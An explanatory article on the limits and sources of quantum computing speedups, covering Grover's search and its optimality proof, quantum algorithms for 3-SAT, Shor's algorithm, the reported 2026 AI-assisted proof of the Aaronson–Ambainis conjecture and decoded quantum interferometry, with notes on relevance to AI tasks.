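The best-known limit on quantum computers still held after October 2026 because it is proven rather than conjectured. It concerns unstructured search, in which one of N items satisfies some condition and the only way to find it is to test items. Each test counts as one query to a black box that answers yes or no. An ordinary computer needs about N/2 queries on average, while a quantum computer needs about √N, and no quantum algorithm can use substantially fewer.

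Grover (1996), in *A fast quantum mechanical algorithm for database search*, introduced the quantum method with the example of a phone directory whose names are in random order, and the method is still called "database search". That name is problematic, as Ambainis explains in *Quantum Search Algorithms*, because accessing N stored entries would take quantum hardware of a size proportional to N. The method is better suited to problems in which a small circuit can test a candidate, such as 3-SAT, where the circuit only has to check each condition.

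### Grover's algorithm step by step

1. Put the machine into an equal superposition of all N items, so that each has amplitude 1/√N.
2. Query the black box once, in a way that flips the sign of the target's amplitude. The probabilities stay the same, since they are squares.
3. Reflect every amplitude about the mean. If the mean is m, an amplitude a becomes 2m − a.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been about (π/4)√N rounds, then measure.

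Suppose there are four items and the third is the target. All four amplitudes start at 1/2. The query flips the sign of the third, which lowers the mean to 1/4. The reflection about the mean then turns each 1/2 into 2 × 1/4 − 1/2 = 0 and the −1/2 into 2 × 1/4 + 1/2 = 1. A measurement therefore gives the third item with certainty after one query. An ordinary search takes one, two or three queries, with an average of 9/4, according to *Quantum Spin Dynamics and Quantum Computation*.

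With more items, one round is not enough. If N is large, the mean stays close to 1/√N in the first round, and the target's amplitude goes from −1/√N to about 3/√N. Each later round adds roughly another 2/√N. The amplitude has to grow to about 1, so the search takes on the order of √N rounds. *Tight bounds on quantum searching* (Boyer, Brassard and colleagues, 1996) shows that the exact chance of success after j rounds is sin²((2j + 1)θ), where sin θ = 1/√N. The chance peaks when (2j + 1)θ is a right angle, which happens after about (π/4)√N rounds.

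A quantum search of N = 10¹² items takes about 785,000 rounds, while an ordinary search takes up to 10¹² trials. The ratio of about 1.3 million is one source of claims that quantum computers are a million times faster. That figure is correct for the number of queries in a search of this size, but for a million items the factor is only about 1,300. The calculation also assumes that a quantum round takes no longer than an ordinary trial, which is far from true on real machines.

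The search has to stop after the right number of rounds, because further rounds rotate the state away from the target. At twice the best number, the chance of success is close to zero. In an example from Boyer and colleagues with 2²⁰ items, about a million, 804 rounds find a single target almost certainly. With four targets, the best number is half as large, and 804 rounds find one with a probability below one in a million. A user who doesn't know the number of targets can pick the number of rounds at random from a small range and widen the range by a fifth after each failure. With t targets among N items, this takes on the order of √(N/t) rounds on average, the same growth as when t is known.

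### Why no quantum algorithm can do better

Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues (1996) proved in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing* that a quantum computer needs at least on the order of √N queries to find one target among N unstructured possibilities. They compared two runs of the same algorithm, one on a black box that answers no to every input and one on a box that answers yes only to a single target.

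When any quantum algorithm that makes T queries runs on the empty box, it is in a superposition just before each query. The weight of an item y at that query is the total probability of the branches that are about to query y. The weights of all N items add up to at most 1 at each query, and so to at most T over the whole run. At least one item therefore has a total weight of at most T/N, which means the algorithm barely queries it when T is much smaller than N.

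Now put the target at that item and run the algorithm again. The two runs differ only on the branches that ask about y. If y has weight w at some query, the changed answer can move the machine's state by a distance of at most 2√w, where distance means the length of the difference between the two lists of amplitudes. Later operations cannot enlarge the shift, because quantum operations preserve distances between states. The shifts from the T queries can at most add up. For a given total weight, their sum is largest when the weight is the same at every query, which means 1/N each time. Each shift is then at most 2/√N, so the final states of the two runs differ by at most

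T × 2/√N = 2T/√N.

If T is much smaller than √N, the two states are almost identical, and no measurement can reliably distinguish a box that has a target from one that doesn't. A reliable search therefore needs T to be at least some fixed multiple of √N. With 10¹² items and 1,000 queries, the distance is at most 0.002, and the quantum machine's best possible chance of finding the target is about four in a million. That is much better than an ordinary computer's chance of one in a billion, but the quantum machine still almost always fails.

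Zalka proved in *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal* that, for any number of queries up to about (π/4)√N, Grover's algorithm gives exactly the highest chance of success that quantum mechanics allows. No quantum algorithm can match that chance with even one fewer query.

The proof of the quadratic limit counts only queries and does not restrict what else the algorithm does, so extra qubits or cleverer operations between queries cannot beat the limit. The proof also does not assume that P differs from NP or that 3-SAT is hard, so a faster 3-SAT algorithm would not invalidate it.

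The quadratic limit rules out a polynomial-time black-box quantum algorithm for NP-complete problems. An algorithm that solves 3-SAT with n variables by testing assignments in superposition, without using the conditions in any other way, needs about 2^(n/2) tests, which is about 10¹⁵ for 100 variables.

The quadratic limit does not prove that NP is not contained in BQP, as Bennett and colleagues stress, because an algorithm can also read the problem's conditions as well as test candidate answers. Classical algorithms that read the conditions solve 3-SAT with n variables in about 1.31ⁿ steps, far fewer than the roughly 2ⁿ tests a classical black-box search needs.

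### The mistake about trying every answer at once

If a quantum computer queries all the candidates at once and is measured straight afterwards, it does no better than a single guess, so it can't simply try all the answers in parallel and read off the best, as people commonly say. One round of Grover's algorithm raises the chance of success about ninefold by tripling the correct answer's amplitude, but with N candidates it takes about √N rounds to make success likely.

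Finding the best item adds another difficulty, since a measurement does not rank the answers. Ambainis describes a quantum method for finding the item with the lowest score. It picks an item at random, uses Grover's algorithm to look for one with a lower score, moves to that item, and repeats until it finds no improvement. On average, each move halves the number of better items. The searches get longer as better items become rarer, and their lengths add up to about √N × (1 + 1/√2 + 1/2 + …), or 3.4√N, before constant factors. Finding the best of N items therefore takes only a few times as long as finding a marked one.

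A quadratic speedup does not make a blind search for a good neural network practical. Even a toy network with 1,000 weights, each either on or off, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible settings. Grover's algorithm would still need about 2⁵⁰⁰ rounds, or roughly 10¹⁵⁰, to search them. Ordinary training avoids such searches by following the slope of the error, which is a kind of structure.

### A million machines

If k ordinary computers divide the items evenly, the search finishes k times faster. If k quantum computers do the same, each searches N/k items in about √(N/k) rounds, so the search finishes only √k times faster. Zalka proved that no arrangement does better, even if the machines are linked and their queries are entangled. In terms of the proof above, k simultaneous queries increase the total weight k-fold, but how far the state moves depends on the square root of the weight.

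The table shows the effect for 10¹² items, counting the trials or rounds that each machine has to perform.

| Machines | Ordinary trials, at most | Quantum rounds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000,000,000 | 785,000 | 1,300,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000,000 | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 785 | 1,300 |

Later work has not changed this. *Asymptotic bounds on quantum partial search algorithm* (2026) combines full searches with partial ones, which find only the block of items that contains the target. The combination beats an established parallel scheme, but only in lower-order terms.

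Parallel search matters for AI because developers already use very large numbers of chips at once. Sevilla and Moreno (2019), in *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence Alignment Research*, suggest treating a quantum computer as a black-box accelerator that usually gives a quadratic advantage and might create a compute overhang. That is a reasonable first approximation, but for search the size of the overhang depends on what the quantum machine replaces. About 1.3 million ordinary processors would finish the search of 10¹² items as fast as one quantum computer, even if a quantum round were as quick as an ordinary trial. A developer who already had that many processors would gain no speed from a single quantum machine, although it might save electricity.

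### Speeding up better algorithms than exhaustive search

Grover's algorithm alone takes about 1.41ⁿ rounds to solve 3-SAT with n variables, which is more than the number of steps good classical algorithms take. A quantum computer can do better by speeding up one of those algorithms instead.

*Quantum Amplitude Amplification and Estimation* (Brassard, Mosca and colleagues, 2000) shows how a quantum computer can speed up randomised algorithms. If a randomised algorithm finds a solution with probability a each time it runs, an ordinary computer has to run it about 1/a times, whereas amplitude amplification needs only about 1/√a runs. The method uses the same steps as Grover's algorithm but starts from the superposition of results that the randomised algorithm produces. It is faster because each quantum round adds a roughly constant amount to the amplitude, whose square is the probability of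 success, while repeating an ordinary algorithm adds a roughly constant amount to the probability itself.

Uwe Schöning's randomised method for 3-SAT starts from a random assignment. If a condition fails, it picks one of that condition's variables at random and changes its value. It does this up to 3n times and then starts again with a new random assignment. Improved versions need about 1.329ⁿ attempts, and Ambainis shows that amplitude amplification reduces this to about 1.153ⁿ.

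A different method, PPSZ, goes through the variables in random order. When a few of the conditions together force a variable's value, it sets that value, and otherwise it guesses at random. Every variable it doesn't have to guess doubles its chance of success. In July, Jiang and Cai (2026) proved in *A Better Analysis For PPSZ For 3-SAT* that it needs at most about 1.307031578ⁿ steps, down from 1.307031594ⁿ in the previous analysis. The bound changed only in the eighth decimal place, which suggests how slowly this line of research was moving three months before ETH fell. PPSZ also consists of repeated random attempts, so amplitude amplification reduces the bound to about 1.143ⁿ.

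| Method for 3-SAT | Growth | Attempts for 100 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | 2ⁿ | 10³⁰ |
| Grover's algorithm on all assignments | 1.414ⁿ | 10¹⁵ |
| Schöning's method, improved | 1.329ⁿ | 2 × 10¹² |
| PPSZ | 1.307ⁿ | 4 × 10¹¹ |
| Schöning's method, improved, with amplitude amplification | 1.153ⁿ | 1,500,000 |
| PPSZ with amplitude amplification | 1.143ⁿ | 650,000 |

The figures exclude the polynomial time each attempt takes. A fair comparison uses the best known quantum algorithm and the best known ordinary one. For 100 variables, Grover's algorithm is about 10¹⁵ times faster than exhaustive search but about 2,600 times slower than the best ordinary method in the table. The best quantum method is about 650,000 times faster than that ordinary method.

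### Backtracking and practical solvers

Most programs used for satisfiability descend from backtracking. A backtracking program sets one variable at a time and abandons a partial assignment as soon as it violates a condition. The partial assignments it visits form a tree, which can be far smaller than the set of all assignments. Such a program need not make random attempts, so amplitude amplification does not apply to it directly.

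Montanaro (2015), in *Quantum walk speedup of backtracking algorithms*, found another way to get nearly the same gain. The computer performs a quantum walk, which spreads amplitude along the branches of the backtracking tree and lets the paths interfere. If the tree contains a solution, part of the starting state stays unchanged throughout the walk, and the computer can detect this. For a tree with T points and n variables, finding a solution takes on the order of √T × n^(3/2) × log n tests. The method works with any rule that chooses the next variable from the current partial assignment, so an improvement to that rule in an ordinary backtracking program carries over.

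The extra factors matter at realistic sizes. With 100 variables and a tree of 10¹² points, √T is a million and n^(3/2) × log n is about 4,600 (with natural logarithms). The quantum walk would need about 4.6 billion tests, a speedup of about 200 before any constant factor. An ordinary program can also stop at the first solution it finds, which may be long before it has explored the whole tree.

Montanaro also describes a speedup that is exponential on average, although the speedup on each problem is only quadratic. For example, in a collection of problems, half might have trees of 4 points, a quarter trees of 16, an eighth trees of 64, and so on for twenty levels. The average tree has about two million points, nearly all of them due to a few enormous trees. A quantum computer reduces the number of steps for each tree to its square root, so half of the problems go from 4 steps to 2, while the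 average over all problems falls from about two million steps to 20. The average running time therefore falls by a factor of 100,000, and this factor grows exponentially with more levels.

Brehm and Weggemans (2024), in *Assessing fault-tolerant quantum advantage for k-SAT with structure*, tested how much of the quantum speedup would remain against a good modern solver. They estimated the resources that Grover's algorithm and quantum backtracking would need on random formulas, and compared these with the measured performance of the winner of a 2023 solver competition. According to a 2019 estimate, a quantum computer might need a day for problems that would take an ordinary computer between 15 and 500 years. That estimate used random formulas of the hardest kind, which have no pattern to exploit. Brehm and Weggemans got similar results for such formulas, but almost all the speedups disappeared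 when they added a little structure to make the formulas more like industrial ones.

The speedups disappeared in the growth rates as well, so larger problems would not bring them back. A quadratic speedup can disappear if the two machines search different trees. The competition solver exploits structure, while the quantum method in the study used very simple rules for choosing variables and spotting dead ends. If the simple rules lead to a tree of 2^(0.5n) points, the quantum computer needs about 2^(0.25n) tests, and it loses to any solver that needs 2^(0.2n). Brehm and Weggemans acknowledge that better rules might restore the advantage in growth, but they expect the practical potential to stay limited. Their result depends on the rules they chose and is not a theorem. Still, it is better evidence about practical planning or scheduling than a comparison on patternless formulas.

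Aaronson (2026) writes in *Before we start on quantum* that quantum computing can dramatically speed up certain tasks but "doesn't really help with others". In December 2025, Aaronson expected some modest benefits for optimisation and machine learning, but thought it would probably be a while before quantum methods beat classical ones in practice. The solver results fit that expectation.

### Adiabatic methods and quantum annealing

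Adiabatic quantum computing, another approach to optimisation, replaces the separate rounds with a gradual physical change. The machine starts in the lowest-energy state of a simple system. The operator then slowly turns the system into one whose lowest-energy state encodes the answer. For 3-SAT, the final energy could be the number of conditions that an assignment violates. If the change is slow enough, the machine stays in the lowest-energy state throughout and ends at an assignment that violates the fewest conditions.

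The necessary time depends on the gap, the difference between the lowest energy and the next one up. A common estimate is that the time grows as 1/gap². For unstructured search the gap can be calculated exactly. At a fraction s of the way through, in units of its starting value, it is

√(1 − 4s(1 − s)(1 − 1/N)).

Halfway through an adiabatic quantum search, the gap between the two lowest energy levels has shrunk to 1/√N, which is one millionth for 10¹² items. Changing the system at constant speed would therefore take time of order N, no better than testing the items one by one. Slowing down only near the halfway point reduces the time to order √N, which matches Grover's algorithm and is the best the square-root limit allows.

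For problems with structure, the gap is usually hard to work out in advance. Researchers have constructed problems whose gap shrinks exponentially as the problem grows, and the method takes exponential time on these. When the method was about fifteen years old, Montanaro mentioned some numerical evidence that it might beat ordinary algorithms on constraint problems, but no proof. Quantum annealers, such as the D-Wave machine that Google and NASA tried, use a noisy version of this method. They don't guarantee a slow enough change, so they may return a good answer rather than the best one.

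### Square-root speedups and the algorithms of 2026

Amplitude amplification halves the exponent of an exponential search, but the running time is still exponential. The quantum version of PPSZ, for example, takes about 2^(0.193n) steps on 3-SAT. If ETH were false, ordinary algorithms could solve 3-SAT in 2^(cn) steps for every fixed c above zero. With a small enough c, an ordinary computer would beat, on large enough formulas, any quantum computer that only reduces the steps of an exponential search to their square root.

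The new algorithms would need impossibly large inputs to catch up. If the unspecified constant in their running time were 1, they would match ordinary PPSZ at about 10⁸⁰ variables and its quantum version at about 10⁶¹². The crossover points that Majdoddin calculated against ordinary algorithms are far larger. At any size that can occur, the quantum version of PPSZ still takes fewer steps.

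## Problems with structure: where quantum speedups are larger

The quadratic limit applies when an algorithm can only test candidates. The limit doesn't apply to factoring because the numbers involved repeat in a regular pattern, which interference can reveal without testing possible factors. The largest claims about quantum computers come from problems with this kind of structure, so anyone judging such a claim has to check whether the task has it.

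A large quantum speedup needs a regularity that a quantum algorithm can exploit through its amplitudes and that ordinary algorithms can't exploit nearly as well. Structure in the everyday sense isn't enough. Industrial scheduling problems are full of patterns, but when Brehm and Weggemans made their test formulas more like industrial ones, the patterns helped the ordinary solver and the quantum advantage disappeared.

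### Period finding and Shor's algorithm

*How Much Structure Is Needed for Huge Quantum Speedups?* (Aaronson, 2022) counts Daniel Simon's and Peter Shor's algorithms among the classics of the subject. Simon's algorithm solves the simpler problem. A black box takes a string of n bits and returns another. Each output comes from exactly two inputs, which always differ by the same secret pattern of flipped bits, and the task is to find that pattern. An ordinary computer has to find two inputs with the same output, which provably takes about 2^(n/2) queries, while a quantum computer needs only about n. For 100 bits, that is about 10¹⁵ queries compared with about 100.

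Shor's algorithm factors a number by finding the period of a sequence of remainders. To factor 15 with 7 as the starting number, for example, we divide successive powers of 7 by 15. The remainders of 7, 7², 7³ and 7⁴ are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then they repeat, so the period is 4. Because 7⁴ leaves a remainder of 1, 15 must divide 7⁴ − 1, which equals (7² − 1)(7² + 1), or 48 × 50. The largest common factor of 48 and 15 is 3, and that of 50 and 15 is 5. Anyone who knows the period therefore has a good chance of finding the factors with simple arithmetic, and can try another starting number if the first one fails. But for a 2,048-bit number, the period can have hundreds of digits, so nobody can compute remainders one by one until they repeat.

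The quantum part of the algorithm finds the period as follows.

1. Put one register of qubits into an equal superposition of the exponents 0 to 15.
2. For every exponent x in the superposition, compute the remainder of 7^x and store it in a second register.
3. Measure the second register. Suppose it shows 4. The exponents still in the first register are then 2, 6, 10 and 14, each with amplitude 1/2.
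4. Apply an operation called the quantum Fourier transform to the first register. The amplitude of each outcome k is now a sum of four contributions, one for each remaining exponent x, and the contribution of x points in a direction kx/16 of the way round a circle.
5. Measure k.

For k = 1, the four contributions point at 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees and cancel. For k = 4, they all point at 180 degrees and add up. The only possible outcomes are 0, 4, 8 and 12, each with probability 1/4. Dividing the outcome by 16 gives 1/4 for an outcome of 4 and 3/4 for an outcome of 12, and the denominator of both fractions is the period. An outcome of 0 or 8 reveals too little, so the operator runs the procedure again. Measuring the exponents right after step 3 would have returned one of the four numbers at random, without revealing the spacing between them.

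Sixteen exponents are enough here because 4 divides 16. In general, the number of exponents is about the square of the number being factored, which makes the surviving outcomes sharp enough for a short calculation to recover the period. For an n-bit number, the computation takes about n³ steps with schoolbook multiplication. The running time of the best published classical method grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential, with an exponent that grows roughly with the cube root of n. The exponential gap is proven only for period finding with a black box, whereas a factoring program can also use the structure of the number itself.

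### Simulating quantum systems

Quantum computers are also well suited to simulating other quantum systems. The state of fifty electron spins has about 10¹⁵ amplitudes, but a quantum computer can hold it in fifty qubits. Richard Feynman suggested this use in 1981, and in 1996 Seth Lloyd showed how to do it for any system whose particles interact only a few at a time.

The energy of such a system is a sum of terms that each involve a few particles. The effect of one term over a short time corresponds to a small gate on a few qubits. The terms act together, so applying each one in turn for the full duration gives the wrong answer. Lloyd's method divides the duration t into r short slices and applies every term in each slice. The error is proportional to t²/r, so doubling the number of slices halves it. A chain of a hundred spins that interact only with their neighbours needs about a hundred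 gates per slice, and the total number of gates grows polynomially with the size of the system and the duration.

Ordinary computers probably can't match this for every system. Any quantum computation can be encoded in the behaviour of some collection of interacting particles, so an ordinary computer that could simulate every such collection in polynomial time could also factor numbers in polynomial time. But this argument applies to the worst case, and many real materials are much easier to simulate.

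Chemists usually want to know a molecule's lowest energy, not its motion. A quantum computer can measure that energy accurately if it starts from a state that already resembles the answer. Finding such a state can be hard even for a quantum computer, and where chemists know how to find one, approximations on conventional computers often work too. In 2023 Garnet Chan and colleagues examined the case for an exponential advantage in these calculations and found no evidence that it holds across chemistry in general. Smaller speedups could still be valuable. Quantum Frontiers' *What is next in quantum advantage?* describes present machines as nowhere near a useful advantage in quantum chemistry or the physics of materials. It gives the next target as a machine with 100 logical (error-corrected) qubits that can run perhaps 100,000 gates.

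### Quantum advantage that better search would not remove

Ordinary algorithms for 3-SAT improved unexpectedly in October 2026, but a theorem from 2018 suggests that even a very good classical search method would not make quantum computers pointless. The theorem concerns the polynomial hierarchy, a series of problem classes built on NP. A problem in NP is to decide whether something exists, such as a satisfying assignment. A problem at the next level is to decide whether some move wins against every reply, and each higher level adds another turn. If P equals NP, every class in the hierarchy equals P.

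In 2009, Aaronson proposed a problem called Forrelation as a candidate for one that quantum computers can solve but that lies outside the polynomial hierarchy. Given two black-box functions f and g on n bits, the task is to estimate the correlation between f and the Fourier transform of g. A single quantum query gives useful information about the correlation, because the quantum Fourier transform acts on all the values of g at once and interference then compares the result with f. An ordinary computer needs roughly 2^(n/2) queries.

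Ran Raz and Avishay Tal proved that a problem of this type lies outside the polynomial hierarchy when algorithms can reach the data only through the black box. Later work used their result to construct a black box relative to which P equals NP but quantum computers are still more powerful than ordinary ones. This doesn't settle what happens without black boxes, but it means an efficient method for 3-SAT would not automatically let ordinary computers match every quantum algorithm.

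### Questions that make sense for every input

Simon's problem and period finding both come with a promise that the input follows a certain pattern, and the algorithm may fail on inputs that don't. Without a promise, exponential savings in queries are impossible for yes-or-no questions. In 1998 Robert Beals and colleagues proved that if a quantum algorithm answers such a question correctly on every input with T queries, an ordinary algorithm can do it with about T⁶. According to Microsoft's *Quantum speedups for unstructured problems*, the company's researchers later used Hao Huang's 2019 proof of the sensitivity conjecture to lower this to T⁴, and showed that no lower power is possible.

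The theorem still allows very large speedups. If a quantum algorithm makes 100 queries, the fourth power allows the ordinary one to need 100 million, a million times as many. The theorem is therefore consistent with a quantum computer being a million times faster at a particular problem, but it rules out an advantage that grows exponentially with the size of a problem that has no promise.

A promise alone is not enough to get an exponential speedup. *The Need for Structure in Quantum Speedups* (Aaronson and Ambainis, 2014) proves this for problems whose answer stays the same when the inputs are shuffled and the outputs relabeled. If there are enough possible outputs, the quantum query count for such a problem is at least the seventh root of the ordinary one. One example is the collision problem, where a function on N inputs either never repeats an output or produces each output exactly twice,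 and the task is to say which. This takes about √N ordinary queries and about the cube root of N quantum ones, or 1,000 against 100 for a million inputs.

An informal test for structure is whether shuffling a list would change the problem. If it wouldn't, the list has no ordering for interference to exploit. Shuffling a periodic sequence does change the problem, because it destroys the period.

### The Aaronson–Ambainis theorem

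There was a large gap between problems with a strict promise about the input and problems with no promise. The promises in the famous algorithms hold for very few inputs. For example, only one in 2⁹⁹⁰ strings of 1,000 bits repeats every ten bits. But an algorithm might be useful if it works on most inputs, or its promise might hold for a tenth of all inputs. Neither the theorem about algorithms that must work on every input nor the one about shuffling covers these cases.

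According to an old conjecture, exponential savings are impossible here too. Suppose a quantum algorithm makes T queries to a string of bits and then accepts or rejects. The conjecture is that an ordinary algorithm can estimate the probability of acceptance to within ε, on all but a fraction δ of the inputs, with a number of queries polynomial in T, 1/ε and 1/δ, regardless of the input's length. Aaronson, in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, dates his work on the question to about 1999. The 2019 in the title refers to a proof by Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein, which they withdrew after Paata Ivanishvili found what looked like a fatal flaw.

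Aaronson and Ambainis had turned the question into one about polynomials. A query can be set up to multiply an amplitude by 1 − 2x, which is 1 or −1 depending on the input bit x. After T queries, each amplitude is a polynomial of degree at most T in the input bits. Probabilities are squares of amplitudes, so the chance of acceptance is a polynomial p of degree at most 2T, with values between 0 and 1.

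The influence of a bit is the average, over all inputs, of the squared change in p when that bit flips. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that if such a polynomial has degree d and its values vary appreciably, at least one bit has influence at least a fixed power of (variance/d). The conjecture would be false without the limits of 0 and 1. For example, the sum of n bits divided by √n has degree 1 and variance 1/4, but every bit has influence 1/n, which becomes negligible as n grows. The limits exclude this polynomial because its largest value is √n.

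An ordinary computer can use influential bits to imitate the quantum algorithm. It queries the most influential bit, substitutes its value into the polynomial, and repeats until the remaining polynomial is nearly constant. The bits' influences initially add up to at most 2T, and each query lowers the expected total by the influence of the queried bit. If every queried bit has influence at least τ, the computer makes at most 2T/τ queries on average.

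#### The proof of November 2026

David Turturean of the start-up Physical Superintelligence posted *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* on 6 November 2026. The paper credits the mathematics to a non-public Anthropic model running in the start-up's research system. Turturean had early access to the model, Claude Fable 5.2, according to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*. The system completed a proof on its third day of running and later improved the result twice, according to Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026).

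The main theorem guarantees a bit with influence at least (variance/d)⁷. AI models also translated this theorem and its proof into Lean, and two independent implementations of Lean accepted the result. Aaronson and Ambainis had already published the argument for the remaining step, from polynomials to quantum algorithms.

Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan then worked out how to explain the proof to people. In August they had proved the conjecture for algorithms that make their queries in a fixed number of parallel rounds. *Quantum Speedups Require Structure or Depth* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) showed that simulating t quantum queries made in d rounds takes at most about t^(d²) ordinary queries, up to a constant in the exponent. Their account of the new proof, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026), builds on fractional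 certificates.

An ordinary certificate is a set of input bits that settles the answer whatever the other bits are. A fractional certificate gives each bit a weight, chosen so that the bits flipped in any change to the answer have a total weight of at least 1. Its size is the sum of the weights. Suppose the answer is the majority of three bits. For the input 111, at least two bits have to flip to change the answer, so weights of 1/2 each are enough, for a size of 1.5. For 110, flipping either of the first two bits changes the answer, so both need weight 1, and the size is 2.

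The central inequality connects these costs to influence. For a yes-or-no function, some bit has an influence of at least

4 × (average of 1/cost, counting only yes-inputs) × (average of 1/cost, counting only no-inputs),

where both averages run over all inputs and count the others as zero. For the majority of three bits, each average is about 0.27, so the inequality guarantees an influence of about 0.29. The true value is 0.5. In general, if half the answers are yes and no certificate costs more than K, some bit has influence at least 1/K².

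Low degree matters because earlier work had shown that a polynomial of degree d with values between 0 and 1 has fractional certificates of size at most about d², where the weights account for how much the polynomial's value changes. The proof picks a threshold near the average value of p and applies the inequality to the yes-or-no function that indicates whether p is above the threshold. Inputs where p is very close to the threshold have large certificates, since a tiny change can push p across, but they contribute little to an average of 1/size. A bound that depended on the largest certificate would fail here. An influential bit for the yes-or-no function then yields one for p.

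Within four days, Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder (2026) gave a shorter proof in *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework*. They had spent four months on a similar approach with ChatGPT's help and lacked only an inequality like Turturean's. Using a special case of that inequality, they showed that if a promise holds for a fraction δ of all inputs, an ordinary algorithm can answer correctly on all but a fraction ε of the inputs that satisfy the promise, with about T⁶/(εδ)² queries.

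#### What it excludes and what it leaves open

Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that the result "doesn't kill quantum supremacy." He said the theorem rules out more-than-polynomial quantum speedups for computing a yes-or-no property of a huge number of random bits, and that most specialists had not believed in such speedups. He also said the result bore out his prediction.

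Search shows how little this rules out. About half the entries in a long list of random bits are 1, so the answer to whether the list contains a 1 is almost always yes. Grover's algorithm is useful when targets are rare, and random inputs hardly ever have only one target among a trillion entries. Girish, Mittal and colleagues (2026) showed in *Distributional Variants of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture* that if the conjecture holds for fair coin tosses, it also holds for coins with any fixed bias. Their result doesn't cover a bias that becomes more extreme as the input grows, as it does in a search for a single target.

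The theorem also allows a large gap between quantum and ordinary computers. With Turturean's exponents, imitating ten quantum queries with ε and δ both at 0.1 could take up to 7 × 10³⁴ ordinary queries. The bound of Huffstutler and colleagues is far lower, at about 10⁸ before an unspecified constant, for a question without a promise and with a tenth of the answers wrong. Under both bounds, a speedup by a large fixed factor at a particular problem size remains possible. Like Grover's limit, the theorem counts only queries, so it does not prove that an ordinary computer could choose them quickly. It also does not apply to Shor's algorithm, because almost no input meets that algorithm's promise.

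Some theorists had hoped to prove that quantum computers are more powerful by first proving it in a setting where every program can consult the same random function. Blanc and colleagues showed that, for typical inputs, such a proof would also yield a proof of quantum advantage without the random function. This narrows theorists' options, because starting with the random function would not be easier.

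The theorem can't rule out a large quantum advantage on real data, because photographs, sentences and protein sequences make up a vanishing fraction of all possible strings of bits. This doesn't show that such an advantage exists, though people sometimes count it in favour of quantum AI. Someone would still have to find a regularity in such data that interference can use.

### A search problem with a random function

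The Aaronson–Ambainis theorem covers only yes-or-no decisions. If the computer has to produce a longer answer, exponential savings are possible even with a random function, as Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry showed in 2022. Their problem uses an error-correcting code, a list of permitted strings (codewords) chosen so that any two differ in many places. A random function marks about half of the possible symbols at each position as good, and the task is to find a codeword whose symbols are all good.

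Any single codeword of length 100 passes with probability 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, and an ordinary computer needs exponentially many queries to find one that does. A quantum computer can easily make a superposition of codewords. It can also easily make one of strings with good symbols, since it can treat each position separately. Combining the two so that only strings with both properties remain is harder. The Fourier transform turns this step into correcting errors in a related code, for which fast methods exist, so a quantum computer needs only a polynomial number of queries.

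This large speedup is for a problem with a great deal of structure, which comes from the code rather than the random function. Yamakawa and Zhandry had to choose that code carefully.

### Decoded quantum interferometry

In 2024, Stephen Jordan of Google and colleagues applied a similar idea to optimisation, in work published in *Nature* in 2025. Their algorithm, decoded quantum interferometry (DQI), looks for solutions that satisfy as many of a problem's conditions as possible. It prepares a superposition in which candidates that satisfy more conditions have larger amplitudes, so a measurement is likely to return a good one. As in Yamakawa and Zhandry's method, preparing the superposition requires a quantum computer to correct errors in a code derived from the conditions. DQI finds better solutions when the computer can correct more errors.

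The showcase is a curve-fitting problem called optimal polynomial intersection. The arithmetic works with remainders after division by a prime number, and each of m points comes with a list of allowed values, about half of all the possible ones. The task is to find a polynomial with a limited number of coefficients that takes an allowed value at as many points as possible. If there is one coefficient for every ten points:

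- a random polynomial succeeds at about 50% of the points;
- the best known fast classical method forces a success at 10% of the points, gets half of the rest by luck, and reaches 55%;
- DQI reaches about 71.8%.

The last figure comes from the formula 1/2 + √(e(1 − e)), where e is the largest share of points at which the decoder can correct errors. The code is of the Reed–Solomon type, also used on compact discs, and standard decoders can correct errors at up to 5% of its points. With e = 0.05, the formula gives about 0.718. The known classical methods need exponential time to reach the same score.

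Two results in 2025 narrowed the range of problems on which DQI has a plausible advantage. Ojas Parekh showed that for MaxCut, the problem of splitting a network into two parts so that as many links as possible run between them, DQI gives a meaningful guarantee only on networks that an ordinary computer can solve exactly in polynomial time. In *Decoded Quantum Interferometry Requires Structure*, Eric Anschuetz, David Gamarnik and Jonathan Lu found that DQI does no better than known classical methods on a broad family of random problems with sparse conditions.

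The curve-fitting advantage still stood at the end of 2025, and other work by Google researchers had made it look easier to demonstrate. They estimated that a quantum computer could solve one case with about 5.7 million of the most resource-intensive type of gate, while known classical attacks would need more than 10²³ trials. But nobody has proved that no fast classical method exists. In October 2025, Pravesh Kothari, Ryan O'Donnell and Kewen Wu eliminated a related quantum advantage by giving efficient classical algorithms for a lattice problem on which a decoding-based quantum algorithm had appeared exponentially faster since 2021. After a year in which AI systems refuted several better-studied hardness conjectures, the remaining advantage of DQI deserves some caution too.

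### Which AI tasks have such structure

One can judge a new task by comparing it with the known cases. A speedup larger than quadratic may be possible if the answer depends on a period or a similar hidden symmetry, if the object of study is itself a quantum system, or if the conditions come from a code that has a fast decoder. If none of these applies, the safest assumption is a quadratic speedup at best, until someone finds an algorithm that does better. The table applies this test to tasks that matter to AI, and includes factoring and curve fitting for comparison.

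| Task | Regularity that interference can use | Largest quantum speedup known |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and scheduling | None known in general | Quadratic, often less against good solvers |
| Searching for proofs | None known | Quadratic in the number of attempts |
| Training a neural network | None known for training as a whole | Depends on the data and how the machine loads them |
| Predicting how molecules and materials change over time | The laws of quantum mechanics | Exponential over known general methods |
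| Finding the lowest energy of a molecule | Sometimes, given a good starting state | Varies with the molecule |
| Factoring | Period | More than polynomial over known methods |
| Curve fitting of the DQI type | Code with a fast decoder | More than polynomial over known methods |

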